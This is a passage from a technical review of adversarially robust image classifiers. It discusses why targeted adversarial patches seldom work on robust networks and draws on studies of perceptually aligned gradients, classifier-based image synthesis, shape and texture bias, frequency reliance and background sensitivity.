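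Errors tend to go to classes that already scored close to the correct one. Seguin and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, both ordinary and robust networks mostly mistake pictures, clean or attacked, for the classes that usually score highest after the correct one. The small gaps between class scores in robust networks therefore make errors easier to cause, but don't make it easy to force an arbitrary target class. In ImageNet-Patch, the target is the same for every photograph, so it rarely scores close to the correct class.

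In *Inequality Phenomenon in L∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, Duan and colleagues (2023) test a network by covering the regions it relies on most with squares of plain colour, which removes image content and adds almost nothing. Chen and colleagues ran this test on their two ResNet18s.

| Colour of the squares | Errors, ordinary network | Errors, robust network |
|---|---|---|
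| Black | 17.6% | 32.3% |
| Grey | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| White | 13.7% | 40.8% |

The robust network makes more errors than the ordinary network with every colour, and about three times as many with white. Its total sensitivity is a fiftieth of the ordinary network's, but the figures Chen and colleagues give for the covered regions imply that a uniform colour change there moves its class score about a quarter as far as the ordinary network's. Because the robust network's top class has a smaller lead, that can be enough to change its answer.

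Grey squares are closest to the average picture and do the least harm. If the squares only hid parts of the picture, their colour should hardly matter, so part of the damage from black and white squares must come from the change in brightness. This may also be why plain rectangles worked so well on the robust network of Yang and colleagues.

### Why a picture of the target is not enough

In the patch experiments of Casper and colleagues on an ordinary ResNet-50, shrunken photographs of the target class left its average probability at 0.24%. Crops from the centre of such photographs, which show details at a larger scale, did no better, at 0.18%. For a picture at the 0.24% average, a patch would have to raise the target's score by about another 6 to give the target a probability of one half.

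Optimised patches of the same size often closed much of that gap. Casper and colleagues made 250 universal patches with each of seven methods and tested every patch on 100 images. They kept only patches that the network did not classify as the target when shown alone. The target's average probability varied widely from patch to patch, but all seven methods did far better than the photographs. Ten of the best patches still gave the target an average probability of 0.31 after the researchers printed and photographed them next to real objects.

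So in an ordinary network, the strongest evidence for a class can come from a pattern that the network would not recognise as that class. The pattern's effect also depends on the rest of the picture. Patches designed to make the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original as "bee" with 55% confidence and the new picture as "fly" with 97%. A bee already looks a lot like a fly, so the traffic light needed to add little evidence. A patch meant to make the network classify any photograph as a banana can't rely on such a resemblance.

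Nobody has tested whether this extends to robust models. If adversarial training removes the response to unusually strong patterns but leaves the response to real objects largely intact, a small patch could supply little more evidence than a small photograph does. The patch could still cause errors by hiding part of the object, but those errors would rarely match the target. However, Croce and Hein's results with narrow frames show that hiding can't be the only cause of robust networks' errors.

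The success of Yang and colleagues' texture squares fits this account better than it fits a general loss of sensitivity. If the robust network's responses had all weakened as much as its gradients suggest, the attack should have needed to enlarge the patch by far more than a quarter to a third. But the squares were fitted to each photograph, so a single universal patch of 50×50 pixels might still supply too little evidence.

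## What class representations look like when turned into images

If a robust network responded only to recognisable parts of an object, a patch that made it predict "banana" would have to look something like a banana. Patterns that don't resemble their target can work well on ordinary networks, but they would not work on the robust one. Researchers can study what a network responds to by mapping which pixels affect a score, changing an image until one class's score is high, or searching for an image that produces a given set of internal features.

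### Input gradients

The input gradient, which attacks follow, has one entry per colour value, so it can be displayed as a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues displayed the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). For the photographs, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them, with no other processing. The ordinary networks' gradients look like noise, while those of the robust networks follow edges and other features that people also notice.

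Tsipras and colleagues judged this by eye and call the experiments "only exploratory". Rescaling also hides how strong the gradients are, so the pictures show where a network is sensitive but not how sensitive it is. A robust ResNet's gradient is about a fiftieth the size of an ordinary one's, but the two look equally bright once rescaled. The pictures also show only the effect of very small changes to the image, whereas a patch makes large ones.

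To study larger changes, the researchers ran untargeted PGD on every network with the same cap on the size of the change, set far above the one used in training. For ordinary networks, the result looks like the original photograph with noise added, while for robust networks it often looks like an example of a different class. Blending that image with the original in varying proportions gives a series of plausible intermediate images.

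In this experiment, following a robust network's gradients produces pictures of other classes, so the gradients contain information an attacker could use. Some defences only seem robust because their gradients give an attacker no useful direction. That is unlikely to be the reason if a patch optimised on a robust network fails to produce its target.

### Raising a class score step by step

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same effect to generate pictures of a chosen class. Their ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 cap of 3. To make a picture of class y, they solved

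x = arg min over x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40 of L(x′, y)

where x₀ is the starting picture and L is the training loss. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the picture changes.

For "banana", Santurkar and colleagues started from a random picture with the typical colours of banana photographs. To get it, they measured the average of the class's training pictures and how their pixel values vary together, then sampled from a normal distribution with those properties. They changed the picture in 60 steps, each time moving it a distance of 1 in the direction that most lowers the loss for the label "banana". Whenever the picture ended up more than 40 from the start, they pulled it back to that distance.

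This is an ordinary targeted attack, except for the starting point and the larger cap. A cap of 40 is about 13 times the training cap. Spread evenly over the picture, it allows each colour value to change by about 26/255.

When an image is adjusted to raise an ordinary network's score for "banana", the score rises quickly, but a person sees little change. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) describes such changes as imperceptible and meaningless. Small changes of that kind barely affect a robust network's score, so raising it takes larger changes, which add visible features of the class.

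Researchers had already produced recognisable pictures from ordinary networks, but only with extra constraints, such as penalties on noisy patterns or a separate image generator. These constraints make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network itself. Santurkar and colleagues used no such constraints, and they mostly show randomly selected results rather than the best ones.

In another demonstration, they used a network trained on nine broad ImageNet classes to push each photograph towards several other classes. The results resemble the chosen classes. But the change to each photograph was capped at 300, enough to shift every colour value by three quarters of its full range, so the demonstration doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

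### How good the pictures are

Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their generated pictures with the Inception Score, which is high if a separate, ordinary network (Inception) classifies the pictures confidently and its predictions cover many classes. The table compares their pictures with real photographs and with those of two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained specifically to produce realistic pictures.

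| Source of pictures | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beats BigGAN, then the leading generator. But it does much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. This distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures.

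Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples often transfer between networks, so they may make Inception overconfident and inflate the Inception Score. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the images are realistic.

Images optimised on a robust network seem to raise the intended class's score in an ordinary network too, while patches made on ordinary networks rarely do so in robust ones. This would make sense if ordinary networks respond to most of what robust networks respond to, and to much else. The comparison is loose, though, because the synthesis changes the whole image and a patch covers only part of it.

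Accuracy and picture quality are also separate. The ImageNet network that generated these pictures classifies only 45% of photographs correctly. A network can also learn to associate a class with something recognisable other than the object itself. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an L∞-robust network to tell horses from zebras, it seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and raising the "horse" score of a zebra photograph didn't turn the zebra into a horse. The networks they trained on the same task with an L2 cap gave sensible results.

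Later researchers have combined robust classifiers with dedicated generators. Kawar and colleagues use a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the chosen class. *MAGIC* (2022) generates pictures from a classifier trained with a low cap, which keeps its accuracy high, and uses a GAN to narrow the search. We can learn less about the classifier from these systems' pictures, because the generator supplies much of the realism.

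### Pictures rebuilt from internal features

Class scores are only the network's last step. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the features in the layer before them. Write R(x) for the features of picture x. Starting from a picture x₁, they looked for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

where x₂ is an unrelated picture. Suppose x₁ shows a dog and x₂ a crab. The search changes the dog picture until the network's features for it match those of the crab.

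With an ordinary ResNet-50, the search succeeds but the picture still looks like the dog, so two pictures that a person would never confuse can have almost identical features. With a robust ResNet-50, the search produces a picture that looks like the crab, though not an exact copy, from different starting pictures. The method also works for photographs of classes that weren't in the training data, so the features aren't limited to those needed to tell the training classes apart.

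The researchers then repeated the search with a limit on the size of δ. With an ordinary network, a small change brings the features close to the other picture's. With a robust network, the features don't match closely until the limit is far above the cap used in training. This matters for patches because, besides showing that a recognisable change can produce the other picture's features, it suggests that an unrecognisable change that does so is hard to find, at least for changes of moderate size.

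Engstrom and colleagues also altered images to raise one feature at a time. In the robust network, raising a given feature produced the same recognisable pattern whether they started from noise or from a photograph, and the test photographs with the highest values for that feature showed the pattern too. Raising one feature added stripes to an object, for instance, and raising another added red limbs. In the ordinary network, the same procedure produced images that looked much like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out.

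These features are smaller units than a class. A patch meant to produce "zebra" might only need stripes, if they activate the right features strongly enough. The patch could then be recognisable as stripes without looking like a zebra.

### Tests with human observers

The judgements above are the researchers' own, and they knew what each picture was meant to show. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed similar pictures to people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial picture that produces the same response in one layer of a network as a natural picture does. Metamers made from the late layers of ordinary networks were often completely unrecognisable to people. Adversarial training made them easier to recognise, but people were still clearly worse at recognising them than the networks were.

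This limits what we can conclude from Engstrom and colleagues' pictures. If two pictures match exactly in a layer, everything the network computes from that layer is the same for both, including the class scores. A metamer that people can't recognise can therefore score as high for "banana" as a photograph of a banana. Some metamers from robust networks are hard for people to recognise, so recognisable content isn't strictly necessary for a high score.

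Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, tested whether image perturbations generated using a network also change what people see. Small perturbations from ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers, but perturbations of the same size from robust networks often did, and could steer people towards a category chosen by the researchers. Robust networks and people therefore share some sensitivities that perturbations from ordinary networks don't expose.

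The two studies are compatible. Gaziv and colleagues show that a robust network's gradients can find changes that matter to people, while Feather and colleagues show that the network can also accept pictures that people don't recognise. Both studies altered the whole picture, so their results don't show what a small square patch could do.

### Attention maps of robust transformers

The attention weights of transformers offer another view. DeiT-S computes its class scores from an extra element called the class token. Each layer has six attention heads, each with its own weights for how much the class token takes from each tile. Croce and Hein plotted these weights for the last layer.

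In the ordinary DeiT-S, most attention maps put weight on only a few tiles, and the maps from the six heads look alike. In the version adversarially trained at 4/255, attention falls on the object, and different heads attend to different parts of it. Croce and Hein note that transformers trained with DINO, which uses no labels, have similar maps. Clear attention maps therefore don't require adversarial training.

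XCiT-S uses a different kind of attention, so its maps show the length of an internal vector, the key, at each tile. Longer keys tend to mark more important regions. The ordinary network's maps pick out meaningful parts of the picture but also have strong responses at random positions, which are missing from the robust network's maps. Across three photographs of dogs, each of the robust network's heads responds to similar features of the animal.

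The stray responses suggest that a patch could take over an ordinary transformer by exploiting tiles that attract attention for no visible reason. But Croce and Hein plotted these maps for only a few pictures, none of them patched. An attention map also shows only where the network takes information from, not which class that information supports, so a robust transformer might still attend to a patch while getting little evidence for the target class from it.

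### Fragile clues and strong ones

One explanation for why robust networks can produce pictures without being trained to is that they rely on robust features. Tsipras and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple artificial task where the label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y in 95% of cases. Each of the d other features is a random number with a small mean, ηy, and a variance of 1, so it is only weakly related to the label.

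With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak clue barely predicts the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label in 99.9% of cases. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes the sign wrong in 99.9% of cases. The same shift can't change the sign of x₁, which is always +1 or −1.

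Ordinary training favours the 10,000 weak clues because they give higher accuracy, while adversarial training favours x₁. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier for this task that is 99% accurate without an attack is at most 19% accurate under one.

The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. The ordinary classifier's gradient is spread over thousands of clues, while the robust one's is concentrated on a single strong clue. If something similar happens in image networks, an ordinary network's gradient would look like noise and a robust network's would highlight visible features such as edges. Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain threshold.

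### Changes that no photograph contains

A different account starts from the fact that realistic pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of colour values. Theorists describe them as lying on a manifold, a thin surface in the space of all such arrays. Some small changes to a picture, such as turning a dog's head slightly, move it along the surface to another realistic picture, but most, such as adding random noise, move it off the surface.

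Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, argue that gradients become recognisable when a network is less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. For random noise u, with u_off as the part that leads off the manifold, they measure

ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

where f is one of the network's outputs. A low ρ means that little of the network's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part.

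They prove that for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold, because f(x + u) − f(x) is then close to the gradient multiplied by u. Since the noise is equally strong in all directions, averaging the square gives the gradient's squared length times a constant, which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. So if a network responds little to off-manifold noise, its gradient must point mostly along the manifold, towards other realistic pictures.

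Adversarial training limits sensitivity in every direction, realistic or not. Srinivas and colleagues attribute its selective effect to the other half of the training objective, which is to classify real pictures correctly. Sensitivity along the manifold of real pictures helps with that, so the network can't lose it without becoming less accurate, but it can lose sensitivity off the manifold with no loss of accuracy.

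For example, suppose that every real picture has two pixels of the same brightness a, and the network needs to output a. Weights of 5.5 and −4.5 do this, as do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If an attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the first network's output changes by 1.0, while the second network's output stays the same. A penalty on large weights selects the second network without reducing accuracy on real pictures.

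Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, using adversarial training, penalties on large gradients and training with random noise. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures. With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than along it. Stronger robustness training reduced sensitivity off the manifold but left sensitivity along it roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

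To measure recognisability without relying on their own eyes, they compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, using a similarity measure based on AlexNet's features. On full-size ImageNet pictures, similarity rose with robustness over the range of robust networks they tested. On pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels, where they also trained excessively robust networks, similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined.

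Recognisable gradients therefore don't depend on adversarial training in particular, and more robustness training doesn't always make them clearer. However, Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why robustness training reduces off-manifold sensitivity in deep networks. The diffusion model they use for comparison is also only a stand-in for the ideal classifier.

An extension of the theory explains why gradients highlight the object and not its surroundings. An ideal classifier would be sensitive only to the parts of a picture that help tell the classes apart. One test added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the robust network.

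This part of the theory may not apply to ImageNet. With many varied classes, almost any background gives some information about the label, so even an ideal classifier could be sensitive to the whole picture. A patch showing water might then raise the score for "container ship".

### Scores as descriptions of typical pictures

Srinivas and colleagues also draw on an older idea, called the energy-based view, that treats a classifier as an implicit generative model. It assumes that e raised to the score Z_y(x) is proportional to how common picture x is among pictures of class y. If so, changing x along the gradient of the score makes it more typical of the class. This would explain why Santurkar and colleagues could generate pictures with a classifier.

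But classification training alone doesn't give the scores this meaning. Adding the same number to all 1,000 scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. That number can differ from picture to picture, which changes the gradients of the scores but not the predictions. An accurate classifier can therefore have scores that are unrelated to how typical a picture is, and the energy-based view doesn't explain on its own why adversarial training helps.

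The other two accounts disagree about what makes ordinary gradients look like noise. Tsipras and colleagues attribute it to clues that predict the class but are easy to alter, while Srinivas and colleagues attribute it to directions in which real pictures don't vary and which therefore can't help classify them. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels at least partly supports the first view, because a network could hardly have learned to classify real photographs from perturbations that contained only meaningless directions. Both effects may well be present, but no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

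### Do recognisable gradients make a network robust?

Robust networks usually have recognisable gradients. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) asked whether the reverse is also true. They found that training networks to have approximately recognisable gradients can increase their robustness.

A network with recognisable gradients would still be easy to fool if those gradients were very large and its logit margin were small. This is because a gradient looks like an object only because of its pattern, while the gradient's size and the margin determine whether a small change can alter the prediction.

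Insensitivity also doesn't guarantee recognisable gradients, as the excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues show. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer for every picture can't be fooled into changing it, but its gradient is zero and so contains no recognisable image.

These studies measure robustness to small changes across the whole picture, so even a strict link between recognisable gradients and that robustness would not explain why adversarially trained classifiers resist targeted patch attacks.

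### Would a targeted patch have to look like its target?

The synthesis experiments show that recognisable patterns can raise a class's score in a robust network. The argument about patches depends on the stronger claim that no unrecognisable pattern of the same size could raise the score enough for a targeted attack to succeed.

The limited search by Engstrom and colleagues supports the stronger claim, but the human tests with metamers and the results of Yang and colleagues count against it. Rectangles of a single colour, which don't look like a leopard or a toaster, often made Yang and colleagues' robust network output the chosen class. That network may be unusual, but on the current evidence it would be wrong to say that a targeted patch must resemble its target.

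A patch also covers a much smaller area. A 50×50 patch changes a picture by an L2 distance of about 43, slightly more than the 40 that Santurkar and colleagues allowed for a whole picture, but all of that change falls on 5% of the picture. Any object in the patch must therefore be small, and the rest of the picture still supports another class.

The closest experiment to a patch is one in which Santurkar and colleagues filled in missing parts of photographs. They replaced a 60×60 square, about 7% of the picture, with its average colour, and then minimised

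L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂

where m is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, and y is the correct class. The second term penalises changes outside the square. The robust network often restored content close to the original. When it didn't, the result was usually still plausible, though some attempts were clearly wrong.

A robust network's gradients can therefore produce recognisable content in an area not much larger than an ImageNet-Patch patch. But an attacker's task is harder than this experiment, in which the surrounding picture already supported the class, the network had only nine classes, and the method discouraged changes outside the square without forbidding them. The same experiment with a wrong class and a strict boundary would be a targeted patch attack on one picture.

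Most published pictures of optimised patches come from ordinary networks. Casper and colleagues show one that makes an ordinary ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. It has fine, rapidly changing patterns and no coherent object, even though their method penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. They made other patches partly on robust networks, but used an image generator to produce them, so any resemblance to real things may come from the generator.

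In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimised patches to help a network recognise the object they are attached to, rather than mislead it. The method is nearly the same as Brown and colleagues' attack, but it uses only photographs of the chosen class. On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.3 percentage points.

These patches don't look much like the objects they stand for. *Unadversarial examples*, a Microsoft post about the same project, compares the patterns to fingerprints that the network has generated for each class. Optimising a pattern on the surface of a jet to best represent "warplane" to an ordinary network produced what looks like splattered paint in bright colours.

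In the 2021 conference version, Salman and colleagues also pasted these helpful patches onto CIFAR-10 pictures of the wrong class. An ordinary ResNet-50 predicted the picture's class 60.3% of the time and the patch's class 31.2% of the time. The second figure is high for patches that weren't optimised to override anything, though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

Salman and colleagues list two robust ResNets with an L2 cap of 3 among their models, but they don't identify any of the patches they show as coming from those networks. Showing a patch from either network would be a simple way to test whether targeted patches on robust networks resemble their targets, especially if viewers had to name what they saw without knowing the target.

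As an alternative to an optimised patch, the researchers in the same paper took the training photograph that the network classified with the lowest loss for each class and shrunk it to the size of a patch. These photographs provide a useful comparison for that test. If a robust network responds only to recognisable evidence, an optimised patch should look like the target class and do only somewhat better than the best photograph. If the optimised patch did far better and people couldn't say what it showed, robust networks would have unrecognisable shortcuts too, and an attacker with access to their gradients could use them.

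## Which visual cues robust models rely on

Robust networks may not recognise objects as people do, even though their gradients can turn noise into a picture of a banana. People rely heavily on an object's outline. If robust networks do too, a small patch might rarely make them predict its target class because it has little room for another object's outline. Researchers have tested whether networks rely on outlines by using pictures in which two cues, such as outline and texture, belong to different classes, or in which one cue is missing.

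### Shape against texture

The best-known test is the cue-conflict test, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. The answer "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. With n_s shape answers and n_t texture answers,

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

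Any other answer is left out of the calculation.

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran this test on three robust networks, trained with an L2 cap of 3, and their ordinary counterparts. Each network gave a shape or texture answer for 669 to 877 of the 1,200 pictures with conflicting cues. On average, 67% of these answers matched the shape in the robust networks, compared with 25% in the ordinary ones.

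The researchers also removed one cue at a time from photographs that both networks in a pair had classified correctly. Cutting a photograph into tiles and shuffling them destroys the object's shape but keeps most of its texture, while a silhouette keeps only the outline.

| Network | Shape bias, ordinary | Shape bias, robust | Shuffled tiles, ordinary | Shuffled tiles, robust | Silhouettes, ordinary | Silhouettes, robust |
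|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% | 34.6% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% | 49.7% | 31.2% | 10.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 22.3% |

The robust networks lose more accuracy when the shape is gone and do better when only the outline is left, but they still misclassify at least three quarters of the silhouettes.

Robust networks are less accurate on clean pictures, which could distort such comparisons. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, included an ordinary network that they undertrained until its clean accuracy was similar to that of the robust ones. They replaced the textures in test pictures from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Of the pictures each network had classified correctly before the change, the ordinary network got 7.3%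 right and the undertrained one 7.2%, compared with 18% to 21% for networks trained with L∞ caps. Lower clean accuracy therefore doesn't explain the difference.

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) adds transformers and people to the comparison. Its cue-conflict score is the share of all pictures classified by shape, so it is lower than the shape bias above. The robust networks in the table were trained at 4/255.

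| | Cue conflict, shape answers | Silhouettes | Coarse detail only | Fine detail only | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 17.4% | 48.1% | 39.0% | 33.7% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 43.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 30.7% | 29.3% |
| XCiT-S12, ordinary | 25.6% | 61.9% | 46.7% | 69.8% | 98.9% |
| XCiT-S12, robust | 46.8% | 63.8% | 39.8% | 37.0% | 47.6% |
| People | 77.6% | 75.3% | 56.1% | 46.4% | 66.1% |

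Adversarial training raises the cue-conflict score in both designs, but the robust networks still score far below people. They also handle changes in contrast much worse than people or ordinary networks do.

### Doubts about the shape test

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the cue-conflict test measures reliance on shape, because style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly and often leaves one of them unrecognisable. When people were shown the texture cues, their agreement on the class was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%.

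The replacement test has 6,000 pictures from 20 classes, each showing a clean shape or a clean texture. The score for a picture is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among all the network's classes, so the score is 0.5 if the correct class ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. On this test, twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed no significant change in shape preference (p = 0.489) and were no more sensitive to either cue. On the old test, adversarial training seemed to raise shape preference more than methods designed to do so.

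This result weakens but doesn't refute the claim that robust networks rely on shape. Kim and colleagues expected adversarial training to make no difference, and they count the match between result and expectation as evidence that their test works, which is partly circular. Their test also presents the cues separately, so it can't show which one a network relies on when they conflict.

Other studies also cast doubt on the old test. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture from cue-conflict pictures. This raised the networks' shape scores, although the objects' shapes hadn't changed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) even dispute the claim that these networks have a texture bias.

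Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen tested networks on silhouettes and shuffled tiles, which don't involve style transfer, and their results still suggest that robust networks rely on shape. But shuffling has its own flaw, because it adds straight edges between tiles, which might confuse a robust network more than an ordinary one.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) examines how networks internally group pictures of scenes whose contents form an abstract shape. An adversarially trained network grouped them mainly by scene, as an ordinary ResNet-50 did, while networks trained on a curriculum modelled on human visual development grouped them by shape. The adversarially trained network's shape bias was also well below the human range. Adversarial training seems to make networks less dependent on local texture without making them use shape as humans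 do.

### Simpler detectors inside the network

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen also looked for internal changes that might explain the robustness. Convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, over their input. The researchers measured how much neighbouring weights differ, averaged over these layers. Adversarial training lowers this roughness from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but raises it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. Smooth filters average out differences between neighbouring pixels. When the researchers added random noise to pictures, the robust AlexNet's first layer filtered out most of it, while the ordinary AlexNet's first layer let it through.

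To find out what later layers respond to, researchers compared the places where each channel (one filter's output across the picture) is active with regions that people had outlined and labelled. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of channels that best match a colour and increased the number of texture channels by 34%. It reduced object channels by 20% and object-part channels by 26%. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog channels and 40 more sky channels than the standard AlexNet.

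Robust networks favour shape but have more texture detectors. To investigate this, the researchers switched off one channel at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. Switching off a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture answers as shape answers in the ordinary AlexNet, but about as many of each in the robust one. A channel labelled "striped" may also respond to the edges that make up an outline, so its label is a poor guide to how the network uses it.

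Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen suggest that robust networks are harder to attack because each channel responds to fewer kinds of input. But the difference is small. On average, a channel in the robust AlexNet responds to 22.4 of the labelled concepts, compared with 26.1 in the ordinary one.

### Coarse and fine detail

A Fourier transform splits a picture into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes such as those across a broad patch of sky, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as fur. In Zhang and Zhu's tests on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, an ordinary network kept 15.8% of its correct answers when shown only the low frequencies, and a robust one kept 71.1%. When shown only the high frequencies, the ordinary network kept 16.5% and the robust one 3.6%.

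Gavrikov and colleagues didn't find the advantage on low frequencies. The ordinary and robust ResNet-50s they tested were about equally accurate on coarse detail. They averaged over several filter strengths and used different images, which may explain the disagreement. In both studies, robust networks do worse when only fine detail is left.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines which image frequencies attacks use. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and then removed the high frequencies. Ordinary convolutional networks classified up to about 40% of these filtered pictures correctly, but accuracy fell to zero as the finer detail was put back, so the attack on these networks depends on middle and high frequencies. In adversarially trained ResNets, low and middle frequencies already cause some of the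 errors, and accuracy doesn't drop suddenly when finer detail returns. Attacks on ordinary transformers also rely on low and middle frequencies, so this pattern isn't unique to robust networks.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares attacks on two ImageNet ViT-B/16 models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The ordinary model relies more on middle frequencies than the robust one. It also relies less on high frequencies than an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. So the common summary that ordinary networks rely on high frequencies and robust ones on low frequencies is too simple for transformers on ImageNet.

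These findings fit the idea that patches lose their targeted effect when they transfer to other networks. The ImageNet-Patch patches were made with ordinary convolutional networks, so they may depend on fine patterns that a robust network largely filters out. Blurring the patches and retesting them on ordinary networks would show how much they depend on these patterns, but no one appears to have published this test. An attacker with access to a robust network could make a patch with coarse patterns instead.

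### Shape preference without resistance

If a preference for shape were enough to stop targeted attacks, other shape-biased networks should resist them too. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) tested ResNet-50s that had learned to rely on shape without adversarial training. One was trained only on stylised pictures, whose textures don't indicate the class, and another on a mixture of stylised and normal pictures. The attacks were universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every picture, with an L∞ limit of 10/255.

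An untargeted pattern optimised on the network under attack reduced accuracy to 7.5% for the ordinary network, 7.7% for the one trained only on stylised pictures and 8.3% for the one trained on the mixture. The researchers then made a targeted pattern for each of the 1,000 classes on each network. Success rates ranged from about 30% to 80%, and most were between 50% and 70%. The network trained on the mixture resisted slightly better than the other two.

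This is strong evidence that a preference for shape is not enough to explain the resistance. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen measured a shape bias of 81% in a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised pictures, compared with 70% in their robust ResNet-50. Like the robust network, it also had more colour and texture channels and fewer object channels than an ordinary ResNet-50. So neither the preference for shape nor the shift to simpler detectors protects a network against targeted universal attacks.

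The patterns for the same target looked different on each network, and Co and colleagues conclude that training on stylised pictures changes which features are vulnerable but does not remove the vulnerability. Accordingly, the network trained only on stylised pictures was the most resistant to untargeted patterns made on other networks. A preference for shape may therefore help explain why transferred patches fail, but it gives little reason to expect patches optimised directly on the robust network to fail too. Whole-picture perturbations also differ from patches, and nobody has run the same comparison with patches.

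### Greater reliance on backgrounds

The cue that predicts a class needn't be part of the object. Ships usually appear on water, so a network can use the water to recognise them. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured this with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and calculated the relative foreground sensitivity,

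RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā the average of the two. If a network is 80% accurate with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects, its RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A network that relies equally on both scores 0.

Of the groups of networks tested, ResNets trained with L2 caps had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. The size of the cap made little difference. The robust ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers replaced backgrounds with plain grey. This result is weaker evidence, since robust networks can be unusually sensitive to large areas of uniform colour.

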